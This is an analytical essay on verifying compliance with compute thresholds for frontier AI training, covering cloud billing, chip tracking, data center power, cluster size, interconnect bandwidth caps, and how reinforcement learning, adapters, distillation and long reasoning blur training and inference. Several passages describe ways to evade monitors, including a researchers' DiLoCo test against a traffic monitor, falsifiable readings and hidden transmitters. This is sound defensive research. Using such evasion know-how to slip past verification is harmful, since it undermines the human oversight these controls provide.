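When a developer rents chips from a provider, the bill is the easiest evidence to use. Heim and colleagues use it to calculate a "compute budget", the most computation the customer could have performed. Readings of how busy the chips were can refine this estimate. Heim and Egan note that customers usually don't share an accelerator, so the provider can assign each chip-hour to one customer.

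A customer's request for chips reaches the provider before there is a bill to examine, and it may be more informative. Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that a customer who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that providers often designed large clusters for a particular customer. The 512 figure reflected a chip shortage and may have changed since. Customers still have to talk to a salesperson before renting tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network, so the provider knows the cluster's size and layout before training begins. Heim and Egan also suggest alerts when a customer's accumulated chip-hours reach 50 and 80 percent of a threshold.

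A company that owns its data centers receives no such bill, so an outsider has to start from chip sales. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, Scher and colleagues consider it practical to track new chips from the factory. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. That quarter's output from one supplier would fill about 20 clusters of the size in the executive order. A threshold that at most 15 companies met in 2024 would probably cover many more today. But sales figures can't show how buyers distribute the chips among buildings or connect them.

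The buildings are hard to hide. Rahman notes that satellite images and power grid monitoring can reveal their physical footprint and power consumption. A cluster at the order's threshold draws roughly 100 megawatts, at the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use of about one kilowatt per H100. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an industry analysis, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) identify the cooling towers and water pipes of a Google training campus in an aerial picture and put its capacity at nearly 300 megawatts.

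Estimating the number of chips from a site's power supply is less certain. Patel and colleagues estimated that for every watt that reached the chips, Microsoft needed another 0.45 watts for fans, cooling and other equipment, and Google about 0.15. A 100-megawatt supply would therefore deliver 69 megawatts to Microsoft's chips and 87 to Google's, about a quarter more. Newer chips also perform more operations per watt, so an owner can raise a site's capacity by replacing old chips, without any change visible in satellite images.

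An inspector also can't identify a data center's tenant or purpose from its power use and pictures of it. SpaceX now rents out some of its data center capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, so the owner of a building may not be the one training there. A White House order of July 2025 on faster permits covers data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Treating these uses as one category makes sense for permits, but an inspector who knows only the size of the load can't tell them apart.

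### Whether a large cluster means a large training run

Using cluster size as a trigger assumes that owners of large clusters use them for large training runs. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, use only a small part of it.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers. For two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took research and development (R&D) spending on computing from stock market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations used to train each released model, a range of utilization rates and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

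| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12 percent without the Hailuo family. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat larger, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

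These figures leave out inference for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. If its final training runs took the same share of R&D computing as at the other three companies, between 9.6 and 22.6 percent, they accounted for only 6 to 14 percent of its combined spending on R&D computing and inference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate that inference makes up 44 percent of all OpenAI's computing.

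Inference alone can reach the executive order's threshold. At Denain and Wu's prices, $2.7 billion pays for 103,000 to 205,000 chips as fast as an H100, running all year. Anthropic most likely spread this work over several sites and kinds of chip, but a provider that ran it all at one site would have had a reportable cluster used only for inference. Scientific machines are approaching the same size. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US nuclear weapons laboratories use for simulations, has about 44,000 accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. That is nearly half of the order's threshold and about 2,700 times the treaty's.

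The leading AI developers do not own or rent most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Some of the remaining capacity may also be used to train large models, but a verifier who investigated every large cluster would spend a lot of time on companies that have no frontier model.

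A single fast network linking a hundred thousand chips is somewhat better evidence of training than the number of chips alone. Heim and Egan point out that a provider can distribute copies of a finished model over many data centers, and each copy needs fast links only within a small group of accelerators. Such a large network would therefore be an expensive way to serve customers. It is not conclusive evidence, because an owner may want to use the same cluster for training one month and inference the next. According to the Transformer article, when OpenAI had around 500,000 accelerators, a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of them for three months, while customers and researchers needed the same chips.

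An operator could still be training a frontier model even if only a small share of its compute goes to final runs. A tenth of 500,000 H100s is 50,000, as many as at the inspector's site, and those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in two months while the rest handled user queries. Small size can rule a site out, but large size is only weak evidence that a site is training a frontier model.

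### One run, several sites

The order's first condition, that the machines be in a single data center, already didn't match industry practice in 2023. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, announced that December, across several data centers. They expected other leading developers to do the same, because no single site could get enough electricity quickly enough.

Distance matters because in conventional training every copy of the model waits for the others before the next step. Light in optical fiber travels about 208,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, before any delay from equipment. Patel and colleagues consider this delay hard to overcome in conventional training. The delay between neighboring campuses is much smaller, with a round trip over 50 miles taking less than a millisecond. In 2024, Patel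 and colleagues described three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form a training cluster of about one gigawatt by 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft planned to link very large campuses across the country. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged such networks technically feasible, with an example of 23 data centers, 4,800 kilometers of fiber and 10 gigawatts of power.

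The single-site condition may have made little difference for the largest developers, because a 300-megawatt campus would have been reportable by itself and the government would have learned of each one separately. But the condition left a gap for medium-sized sites. Two linked campuses with 60,000 H100s each could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 24 days, and neither would have counted as a large cluster at 16-bit speeds. The order repeated the condition in its provisional test for foreign customers of American cloud companies. That test covered a model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a reportable cluster, so it would not have covered a foreign customer's run on those two campuses.

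Commerce's proposal removed the condition but left it unclear whether fiber between two cities would count. The explanatory part of the document requires only "networking" above 300 Gbit/s, but the rule itself requires "data center networking", and a company could have argued that intercity fiber doesn't qualify. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by treating chips networked to work together as one set, however far apart they are. But to apply that definition, an inspector has to know that the two campuses are working on the same job, and can't learn this by counting their chips.

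## Traffic between accelerators

Servers that train one model together have to exchange data, whether they are in one building or on two campuses, and a meter on the cables between them can record how much. Researchers have proposed both measuring this traffic and capping it. Both approaches rely on training needing to send much more data than inference.

Engineers rate network links in bits per second but measure models in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) carries 125 megabytes per second (MB/s). The proposals use both units, and a limit of 1 Mbit/s is eight times stricter than one of 1 MB/s.

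### The argument from bandwidth

The argument has three premises:

1. A large training run has to synchronize many copies of the model.
2. Each synchronization moves about as much data as the model's weights.
3. Separate copies of a model that serve users have no need to synchronize.

Training uses many copies of the model because a single copy would take too long. According to Scher and Thiergart, each copy of Llama 3.1 405B occupied 128 H100s for most of pretraining. At 40 percent utilization, one group of 128 would have needed about 24 years to finish the run alone.

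A gradient has one number for each weight, so adding more copies of the model speeds up the run but doesn't reduce how much data each copy sends and receives at every step.

An inference server, by contrast, takes in text and returns text. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or roughly two bytes, can identify any token.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the gap with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. They assume two bytes per number in the gradient, ten seconds per training step, and a node (a group of accelerators with fast links to one another) of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second in inference. Then each node has to carry

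training: 671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes / 10 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^11 bytes per second in each direction

inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

These figures differ by a factor of 100,000 when rounded to 10^11 and 10^6. The inference figure is a high estimate because many real systems process fewer tokens.

Scher and Thiergart had made a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and found that training needed 131 GB/s and inference 85 kB/s, a ratio of 1.5 million to one. They estimated that if a developer synchronized a hundred times less often and compressed each exchange a hundredfold, training would still need 13.1 MB/s, about 150 times as much as inference. They describe this adjustment as rough, partly because the compression result came from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

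Commercial practice is consistent with the argument, at least for models that fit on one server. A Cisco design guide treats the network between GPUs in different servers as optional for pure inference, but calls for at least 200 Gbit/s per GPU for training and fine-tuning. The cloud company CoreWeave tells customers who train on several nodes to use a dedicated interconnect instead of the ordinary Ethernet (*What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP*). Where a provider keeps the two networks separate, the dedicated one is an obvious place to meter traffic.

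Training can also run at less than the ideal network speed. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 175 billion parameters on servers connected by 100 Gbit/s (12.5 GB/s) links. A limit meant to stop training therefore has to be far below normal data center speeds.

Groups of accelerators that exchange almost no data aren't jointly training a large model by conventional methods. Heavy traffic between them doesn't establish that they are training one, because other kinds of work also require communication.

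### From the Fixed Set to prototypes

The idea of pods with slow outside links comes from Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. In their 2024 "Fixed Set" proposal, the manufacturer would build the restriction into the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser variant, in which an adjustable cap limits either how many other chips each chip may connect to or its total bandwidth.

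Selling chips this way could support export controls, because a smuggled pod would be of little use for frontier training. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets as a feature that might qualify a chip for easier export. But a limit set at the factory is hard to tighten later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects only modest near-term benefits from fixed sets, because training methods that need less communication may soon make them ineffective.

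Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network. In their design, special switches connect each pod to the rest of the data center at either full speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or a very low speed. Inspectors and security cameras monitor each switch's position. The design works with existing chips, and the parties can change the limit as training methods improve. But a country that leaves the treaty can remove the limit just by replacing its networking equipment.

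They suggest 1 Mbit/s, or 125 kB/s, as an example of the low speed. That is somewhat above the 85 kB/s their inference pod needs and about a hundredth of what the low-communication run would need. They also consider a developer that splits one very large model by layers over 128 pods, so the pods pass intermediate results to each other instead of gradients. Each token would then require sending about 10,000 bytes at each crossing between pods, so the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even with a hundredfold improvement, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

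Two groups built prototypes in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin wrote software that measures traffic between servers and tested it on real training and inference. They report that Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a bandwidth limiter for individual trays, the removable server units in a rack. The limiter runs on data processing units (DPUs), programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic.

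A limiter only has to count bytes and hold them back. Some other proposals require a device that also records a fingerprint of all the traffic passing through it, so that a verifier can later check the contents against the declared work. Amodo Design's engineers also tried this, in *Network Traffic Hashing*. The DPU they tested could fingerprint only about 162 Gbit/s of their 400 Gbit/s target, so they had to use a server with a powerful processor instead.

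### A test on four A100s

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers with two A100s each, connected by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. They spread each model's weights over all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s for both models.

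Traffic between the servers was also measured during inference with three kinds of model. A 70-billion-parameter language model that answered questions produced about 10 kB/s on average, with short spikes when requests arrived. Training had produced 200,000 to 300,000 times as much. A model that generated one large image every two seconds reached about 700 kB/s. A model that generated five-second videos produced less traffic than the image model because each video took so long to compute.

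Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB/s. All three inference jobs stayed below it once they were running, and both training jobs exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. But the image generator came close to the limit with only four GPUs, and a larger group would send more images. Even for text, the 72-GPU node in the DeepSeek example would need 1.4 MB/s. The limit therefore has to grow with the size of the group. In their proposed inspection procedure, they also give 1 to 10 Mbit/s as a reasonable default, but a limit in the lower half of that range would have blocked their own image generator, which sent 700 kB/s (5.6 Mbit/s).

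Permitted work also broke the limit at the start of every inference job, when a server loaded the model's weights. The researchers propose that the verifier judge total traffic over a longer period, allow rare bursts, or require operators to load weights from a trusted server that first checks whether the model is allowed. A tight cap needs an exception of this kind because loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 kB/s would take 75 days.

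Finally, the researchers tried to evade the monitor by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps (here 500) before the servers average their changes. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, roughly a hundredth. The monitor still flagged the run, because the servers exchanged their changes in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the alarm level.

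Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their attempt was naive. They used the method as published and did nothing to disguise the bursts. Their monitor also recorded traffic only every 15 seconds, so it could in principle miss a brief burst between two readings. As a backup, a second alarm was triggered by more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour, and a single exchange of this model's weights is several times larger than that. The software ran on the servers it was monitoring, where an operator could falsify the readings.

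### Why a cap is stronger than an alarm

The verifier gets an alarm only after an exchange has happened. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and the servers can exchange an update of that size in less than two minutes at the speeds of the low-communication test. The servers will have continued training by the time anyone responds to the alarm.

With a hard limit of 1 MB/s, the same exchange takes

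16 × 10^9 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

At 1 Mbit/s, the exchange would take about 36 hours. This delay doesn't depend on how often a monitor takes readings or whether the verifier interprets them correctly. A reliable alarm would have much the same effect on an operator afraid of being caught, who would have to accept the same delay to avoid triggering it. A cap also works against an operator who expects to finish before the verifier can act.

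The more data a run has to send, the more a cap slows it. At 1 MB/s, the 10 TB from the conventional run would take almost four months, but the 100 GB from the low-communication run would take only 28 hours, which is tolerable for a developer who wants a small model. A model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would need more than 15 days for each uncompressed exchange, and nearly four hours even with hundredfold compression. The cap is therefore most effective against very large models, which most rules on frontier AI are meant to cover.

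Letting operators load models weakens the cap somewhat. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, opening the fast connection once every 48 hours. At Llama's pace, copies that could synchronize only then would each have to train alone for about 28,000 steps. In an experiment Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 1.1 billion parameters already did worse when its copies synchronized every 500 steps than when they did so every 125. The verifier could also make the exception one-way, because loading a model, unlike training, doesn't require sending data out of the pod.

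AI developers already use similar caps for another purpose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic restricts outgoing traffic to make its models' weights harder to steal. Those limits usually apply to a whole data center and would not affect the links inside it. A thief might also be willing to wait ten hours to move a model's weights, but a developer who had to wait that long after every training step could not train a frontier model.

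### Inference that spans many servers

In the four-GPU test, each inference model fit on a single server. The traffic between servers consisted of requests and answers, as the third premise predicts. Frontier models are often too large for one server, and then inference sends a lot of data between servers as well.

*Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026), a presentation for the chip networking company Lightmatter, shows a mixture-of-experts model spread over a rack of 18 trays. Each tray holds a different expert, one of the model's sub-networks, and four accelerators in the tray share its arithmetic. They combine their results at every layer, and the trays exchange data all-to-all because different tokens need different experts. The software company VMware says that fast links between servers are critical for this kind of inference and that communication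 often limits its speed.

A traffic cap at a boundary that split such a rack would stop permitted work. Suppose an operator serves Llama 3.1 405B with half its layers on each side of the boundary. Between layers, the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kB instead of two bytes. At the 40,000 tokens per second that Scher and Thiergart assume for a pod of 128 H100s, about 1.3 GB/s would cross the boundary. That is more than half of the lower training figure in the four-GPU test.

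Cached context causes even more traffic. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the reply. Some services read prompts on one group of accelerators and write replies on another, so they have to move the cache between the two groups. The networking company 1Finity (2026) lists the cache among the things that inference across a network depends on.

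For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes up about 516 kB per token at two bytes per number. A 10,000-token prompt takes up 20 kB as text but 5.2 GB as a cache, which would take almost an hour and a half to send at 1 MB/s. A pod that read 40,000 tokens per second and sent every cache elsewhere would produce about 21 GB/s of traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that conventional training needs 131 GB/s, which would be about six times the pod's traffic instead of 1.5 million times. The pod would also send about 1,600 times as much data as their low-communication training run. Newer models often have smaller caches, but these are still far larger than the text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test systems that reuse or move caches.

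The premise about inference is still correct, since these exchanges occur within one copy or between groups that handle the same request. But it only helps a verifier if the boundary encloses the whole serving system, including the groups that share a cache. Alternatively, the operator can resend the text and let the receiving pod rebuild the cache. In Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, for example, a 2026 design that the company has not yet built, every request contains the full conversation, and a router sends it to a randomly chosen pod.

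Lucid estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs running a current frontier model could read about 450,000 tokens per second. As text, this is 5 or 6 MB/s, with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Requests with many images could raise it to 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid therefore proposes a cap of 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s, per rack. The operator would have to do extra computation under this cap, and move web searches, code execution and other tools out of the pods, because these tools need their own network connections.

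### Scientific computing

The argument allows for substantial communication in scientific programs. Weather models, for example, commonly divide the atmosphere into blocks and assign one to each accelerator. At every time step, the accelerators exchange the values along the edges of neighboring blocks, because wind and heat move between blocks.

Suppose each block is 500 by 500 grid columns, with 100 levels of altitude and ten quantities, such as temperature and humidity, each stored in four bytes. One side of a block then holds 2 MB of edge values. A pod of 128 accelerators that covers a rectangle of 8 by 16 blocks has 48 block sides on its perimeter, so 96 MB would cross the boundary at each time step. At one step per second, the traffic would be nearly 100 times the 1 MB/s limit and almost 800 times the 1 Mbit/s limit, but just under Lucid's cap. Programs that need data from the whole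 grid at every step, such as some that use Fourier transforms, could send much more.

An alarm would therefore flag many ordinary simulations, and a cap would slow or stop them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list weather simulation among the workloads they did not test. A record of which accelerators exchange data might help distinguish simulation from training, because accelerators simulating blocks of atmosphere exchange data mainly with those simulating neighboring blocks, while accelerators training copies of a model must all arrive at the same average. Total bytes don't show this difference, so a verifier who relies on totals would have to exempt scientific machines from the limit and check them in some other way, and an exempt machine could also be used for training.

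### Where the boundary has to be

The boundary has to enclose everything that serves one request and as few other accelerators as possible. A limiter on each tray, like Amodo's, works for models that fit in a tray. In the rack that Madhavan describes, the tray limiters would have to leave the links between trays unrestricted, and the verifier would need another limiter around the rack.

Monitoring has to cover every connection that crosses the boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype covered only the main network link and the internal connections of each server. A complete monitor would also have to cover management networks. Scher and Thiergart point out that even 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals, in case someone hides a transmitter inside.

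The published limits differ widely, partly because the groups behind them are so different.

| Proposal | Accelerators inside the boundary | Limit | Limit in bytes | Time to send one full gradient of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mbit/s | 125 kB/s | 75 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 8 Mbit/s | 1 MB/s | 9 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 1 Gbit/s | 125 MB/s | 1.8 hours |

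Lucid's limit is almost ten times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimated for low-communication training of a model as large as Llama, so the limit alone would not stop such a run. But Lucid is mainly concerned with models about ten times larger than today's frontier models, which it assumes have 6 trillion parameters. The weights and other data needed to train a 60-trillion-parameter model would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks. Parts of each copy of the model would then have to communicate constantly across the boundary, and the random router would make it hard to send intermediate results to the right rack.

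An analysis that Lucid produced with Claude estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. The estimate assumes that auditors control which racks each router serves. If the operator could choose, the run might need only about 25 times as many. These estimates exclude models that fit in a single pod. Lucid expects that a later system that recomputes samples of the work would have to deal with those.

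A traffic limit doesn't prevent training inside the boundary, and the amount of training that fits there is growing. At 40 percent utilization, Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s would take about 229 days to perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Under Lucid's assumptions, a GB200 rack performs about 2.9 × 10^17 useful operations per second in training. It would reach the treaty's ceiling in 40 days and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 13 months, without sending any gradients to another rack. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computation, and reinforcement learning or training that changes only a few weights may stay below the traffic limit even across several pods.

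Regulators could shrink the pods as chips get faster, but operators need larger groups to serve larger models. GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale* reports that Delos Data announced a server design in May 2026 that is meant to link thousands of GPUs for inference. This is a vendor's plan and doesn't prove that inference needs groups this large. But if operators adopted such systems, a pod large enough for permitted inference would also be large enough for serious training. A thousand GB200s, at the speed Lucid assumes, could reach 10^25 operations in about a month.

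## Where training ends and inference begins

A pod big enough to serve a frontier model can also do a fair amount of training, so a verifier still has to work out what the pod is being used for. The methods described so far assume that training is a distinct activity and the one worth flagging. Both assumptions were reasonable a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on methods that combine training with inference.

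### What the backward pass adds

The factor of three between training and inference comes from the arithmetic in each layer of a model. Take one layer, with a table of weights W and an input x. The forward pass computes

y = W · x

which takes two operations per weight for each token. The backward pass starts from g, the slope of the error with respect to y, and uses it to compute two more products:

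slope for the input = Wᵀ · g

slope for the weights = g · xᵀ

Inference runs only the forward pass, which multiplies each layer's input by its weights. Training adds a backward pass with two more matrix products per layer. One gives the gradient for the input, which carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other gives the gradient for the weights, which shows how to change them. Each product takes as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes three times as many operations as inference on the same input.

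Hardware measurements also differ depending on whether a model is reading text or writing it, which can mislead a detector. In pretraining, the model has the whole text and can process thousands of tokens in parallel. A model that writes a reply has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory for each one. Serving many users together lets the chip use each fetch for all of them, but the arithmetic units still spend a lot of time idle. A detector tuned to recognize training may therefore partly recognize parallel processing, which also happens when a model reads a long prompt or scores many documents.

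### Reinforcement learning

Unlike pretraining, which uses existing examples, reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on examples it produces itself. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the successful attempts more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one version that rewards outputs people prefer and another that uses "verifiable rewards" for tasks such as mathematics and code.

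*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2N operations to generate each RL token and 6N to train on it, where N is the number of parameters. By this count, generation is a quarter of the work, or 40 percent if the developer throws away half of the attempts before training on them.

Generating attempts takes far more energy than training on them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) analyzes the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the larger of its two reasoning models, which has 32 billion parameters, generating attempts used 87 percent of the energy in the last stages of training, which were mostly RL. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that trained on them sat idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for more.

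In this run, the generating chips drew an estimated 600 watts each and the training chips only 130 to 220, the opposite of what an inspector with a power meter might expect. Morrison and colleagues describe the generating part as functionally identical to large-scale inference. A frontier developer may keep its training chips busier, but most of the load would still look like that of a busy chatbot.

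The share of training that goes to RL depends heavily on the unit. Those last stages took about 97,000 H100-hours, or 8 percent of the chip-hours that went into the final version of the model. But the training chips processed only 18.7 billion tokens, which makes

8 × (32 × 10^9) × (18.7 × 10^9) ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 operations.

If the earlier stages ran at 40 percent utilization, this is about 0.3 percent of the model's total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out discarded attempts and the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Morrison and colleagues put RL at 17 percent of the whole project's computing, including experiments and failed runs but not synthetic data.

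Leading companies rarely disclose this split, and their share may be larger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining to adding large amounts of RL to an existing model, the approach that produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on a model with 20 million parameters, in which the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the computing budget grew. Llama 3.1 405B has about 20,000 times as many parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about frontier models.

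RL also produces different traffic from pretraining. The generating chips send their attempts to the training chips, about 20 kB for 10,000 tokens, and receive updated weights, which take up 64 GB for a model of this size. Only the training chips have to exchange and combine gradients, and they may be few enough to fit in one pod. A monitor at the edge of a generating pod would therefore record large transfers in and almost nothing out.

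A verifier has to let operators load models for users, which looks the same as sending new weights to a pod that generates outputs for reinforcement learning (RL). A pod that serves customers needs new weights only when the operator changes the model, but a generating pod needs them throughout the run. A one-way exception for loading models would therefore also need a limit on how often an operator can use it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test RL, and they warn that interconnect limits may not be effective against it.

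### Small adapters

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of new ones. For example, the developer might add two tables of 16,384 by 16 weights alongside a table of 16,384 by 16,384. Together, the new tables have 1/512 as many weights as the original.

When most of a model's weights are frozen, training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, where N is the number of parameters. The computer still has to carry the error back through the frozen weights, but it doesn't have to calculate how to change them. Inference takes about 2N operations per token, so this kind of training takes only twice as many.

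The traffic falls much further. If every table shrinks by the same factor, an exchange at 1 MB/s takes less than half an hour, compared with nine days for Llama's full gradient. The chips also spend less time waiting for each exchange, so the regular dips in power that could reveal pretraining would probably be shorter and harder to find.

Adapter training is usually too small to show up in total compute. Training an adapter for Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, which the inspector's 50,000 accelerators could perform in 82 seconds at 40 percent utilization. This may not matter, because the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose bans fine-tuning only above 10^23 operations, about 60 times as much. It would matter if adapters could replace full training on a large scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list pretraining with LoRA among the methods that researchers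 still need to assess.

### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

Using a model to write training data requires only forward passes. Olmo 3's developers did this on Frontier, an American scientific supercomputer, and trained the models on a separate cluster in Texas. Data generation took about 4.9 million GPU-hours and, by Morrison and colleagues' estimates, used slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined. An inspector in Texas would have missed this work, which would have appeared as inference to an inspector at Frontier.

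In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher has 400 billion parameters and the student 8 billion, the teacher needs 2 × 400 billion operations to generate each token and the student needs 6 × 8 billion to learn from it, so inference makes up 94 percent of the total compute. If the teacher passes on only text, the traffic is about two bytes per token. If it passes on its probability for every word in a vocabulary of 128,000, the traffic is about 256 kB per token, which a monitor would notice. The teacher may also belong to another company, whose meters would then record the inference as ordinary customer use.

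Bulk evaluation looks almost the same as the generation step of reinforcement learning (RL). In both, chips run a model on thousands of problems, with many attempts at each, but no training step follows an evaluation. Both also tend to run at a steady load, while a public service has busy and quiet hours. Power readings might therefore distinguish these jobs from a public service, but they can't show whether the developer will use the answers to change a model.

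Experiments are also physically training, even though providers may leave many of them out of the legal compute total. Experiments and failed runs took 82 percent of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, not counting data generation. At such a developer, most of a perfect training detector's alarms would be for runs that never led to a released model.

### Models that keep learning and models that think longer

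Companies usually train a model and then release it, so a verifier can expect that training should have stopped by the time the model is in use. This doesn't hold for a model that keeps learning from its users. Suppose the Llama-sized service in the earlier example, which processes 47 trillion tokens a year, also trained on 1 percent of them, using three times as much compute per token as serving does. Its yearly compute would rise by only 3 percent, which could easily come from growth in demand. But that increase would amount to about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, more than the proposed treaty allows for a whole training run.

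Network traffic would be a better clue than total compute that a deployed model is still being trained, because every copy of the model has to receive the changes. If the operator sends them once a day, or sends only an adapter, they may look like routine software updates. A legal count of training compute that includes this later training would also never be complete, because training could continue for as long as the model is in use.

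Long reasoning poses a different problem because it involves no training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token reply, it performs about 50 times as many operations as it would for the reply alone. The reasoning can stay on the server, so network traffic hardly changes. An observer measuring compute and traffic would correctly conclude that this is a large amount of ordinary inference. It is therefore unclear whether regulators should look only for training.

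### Whether training is still the thing to flag

In April 2026, Ansari named distillation, fine-tuning and distributed training as ways around a training threshold. That September, in *Beyond Training*, Ansari argued that even an accurate count of training operations would miss much of what makes a model capable. Models gain ability after training when they reason for longer, make repeated attempts or use software tools. The EU's threshold and the former American one do not count inference. According to Ansari, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference at inference time.

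Those two figures are illustrative, not measured, and the saving shrinks with each answer the smaller model gives. Suppose the model has 50 billion parameters and needs 10,000 extra tokens for each answer. Each answer then takes an additional 10^15 operations, so the saving of 9.9 × 10^25 operations lasts for about 100 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day would use that up in just over three months. A group that needs only a million answers would use about 0.001% of it, and could be a serious concern if the answers helped it to build a weapon.

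A meter that counts all operations at a site includes this extra inference, so the gap is mainly in rules about training. Cloud providers already record how many tokens each request uses, and Ansari rates this kind of accounting as ready to deploy. A verifier who knew the model's size, N, could multiply the number of tokens by 2N and compare the result with the operations the site performed. But the records come from the operator, and Ansari finds no inference-stage mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

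The main reply is that the other methods depend on pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that they mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. The experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* support this for small models. With a low budget, cutting pretraining short to leave more for RL gave a worse result, because RL could not make up for the weaker starting point.

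Pretraining also produces weights that can be reused. The developer pays for the training run once and can then copy the weights at almost no cost, though a thief could also steal them. With long reasoning, the developer pays again for every answer. This difference is a good reason to give large training runs special attention, even if they are no longer the only source of progress.

Later measurements count against an early version of the opposing argument. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that progress through pretraining might be "hitting a wall". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measurements, which Pachocki published in November 2026, instead show a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

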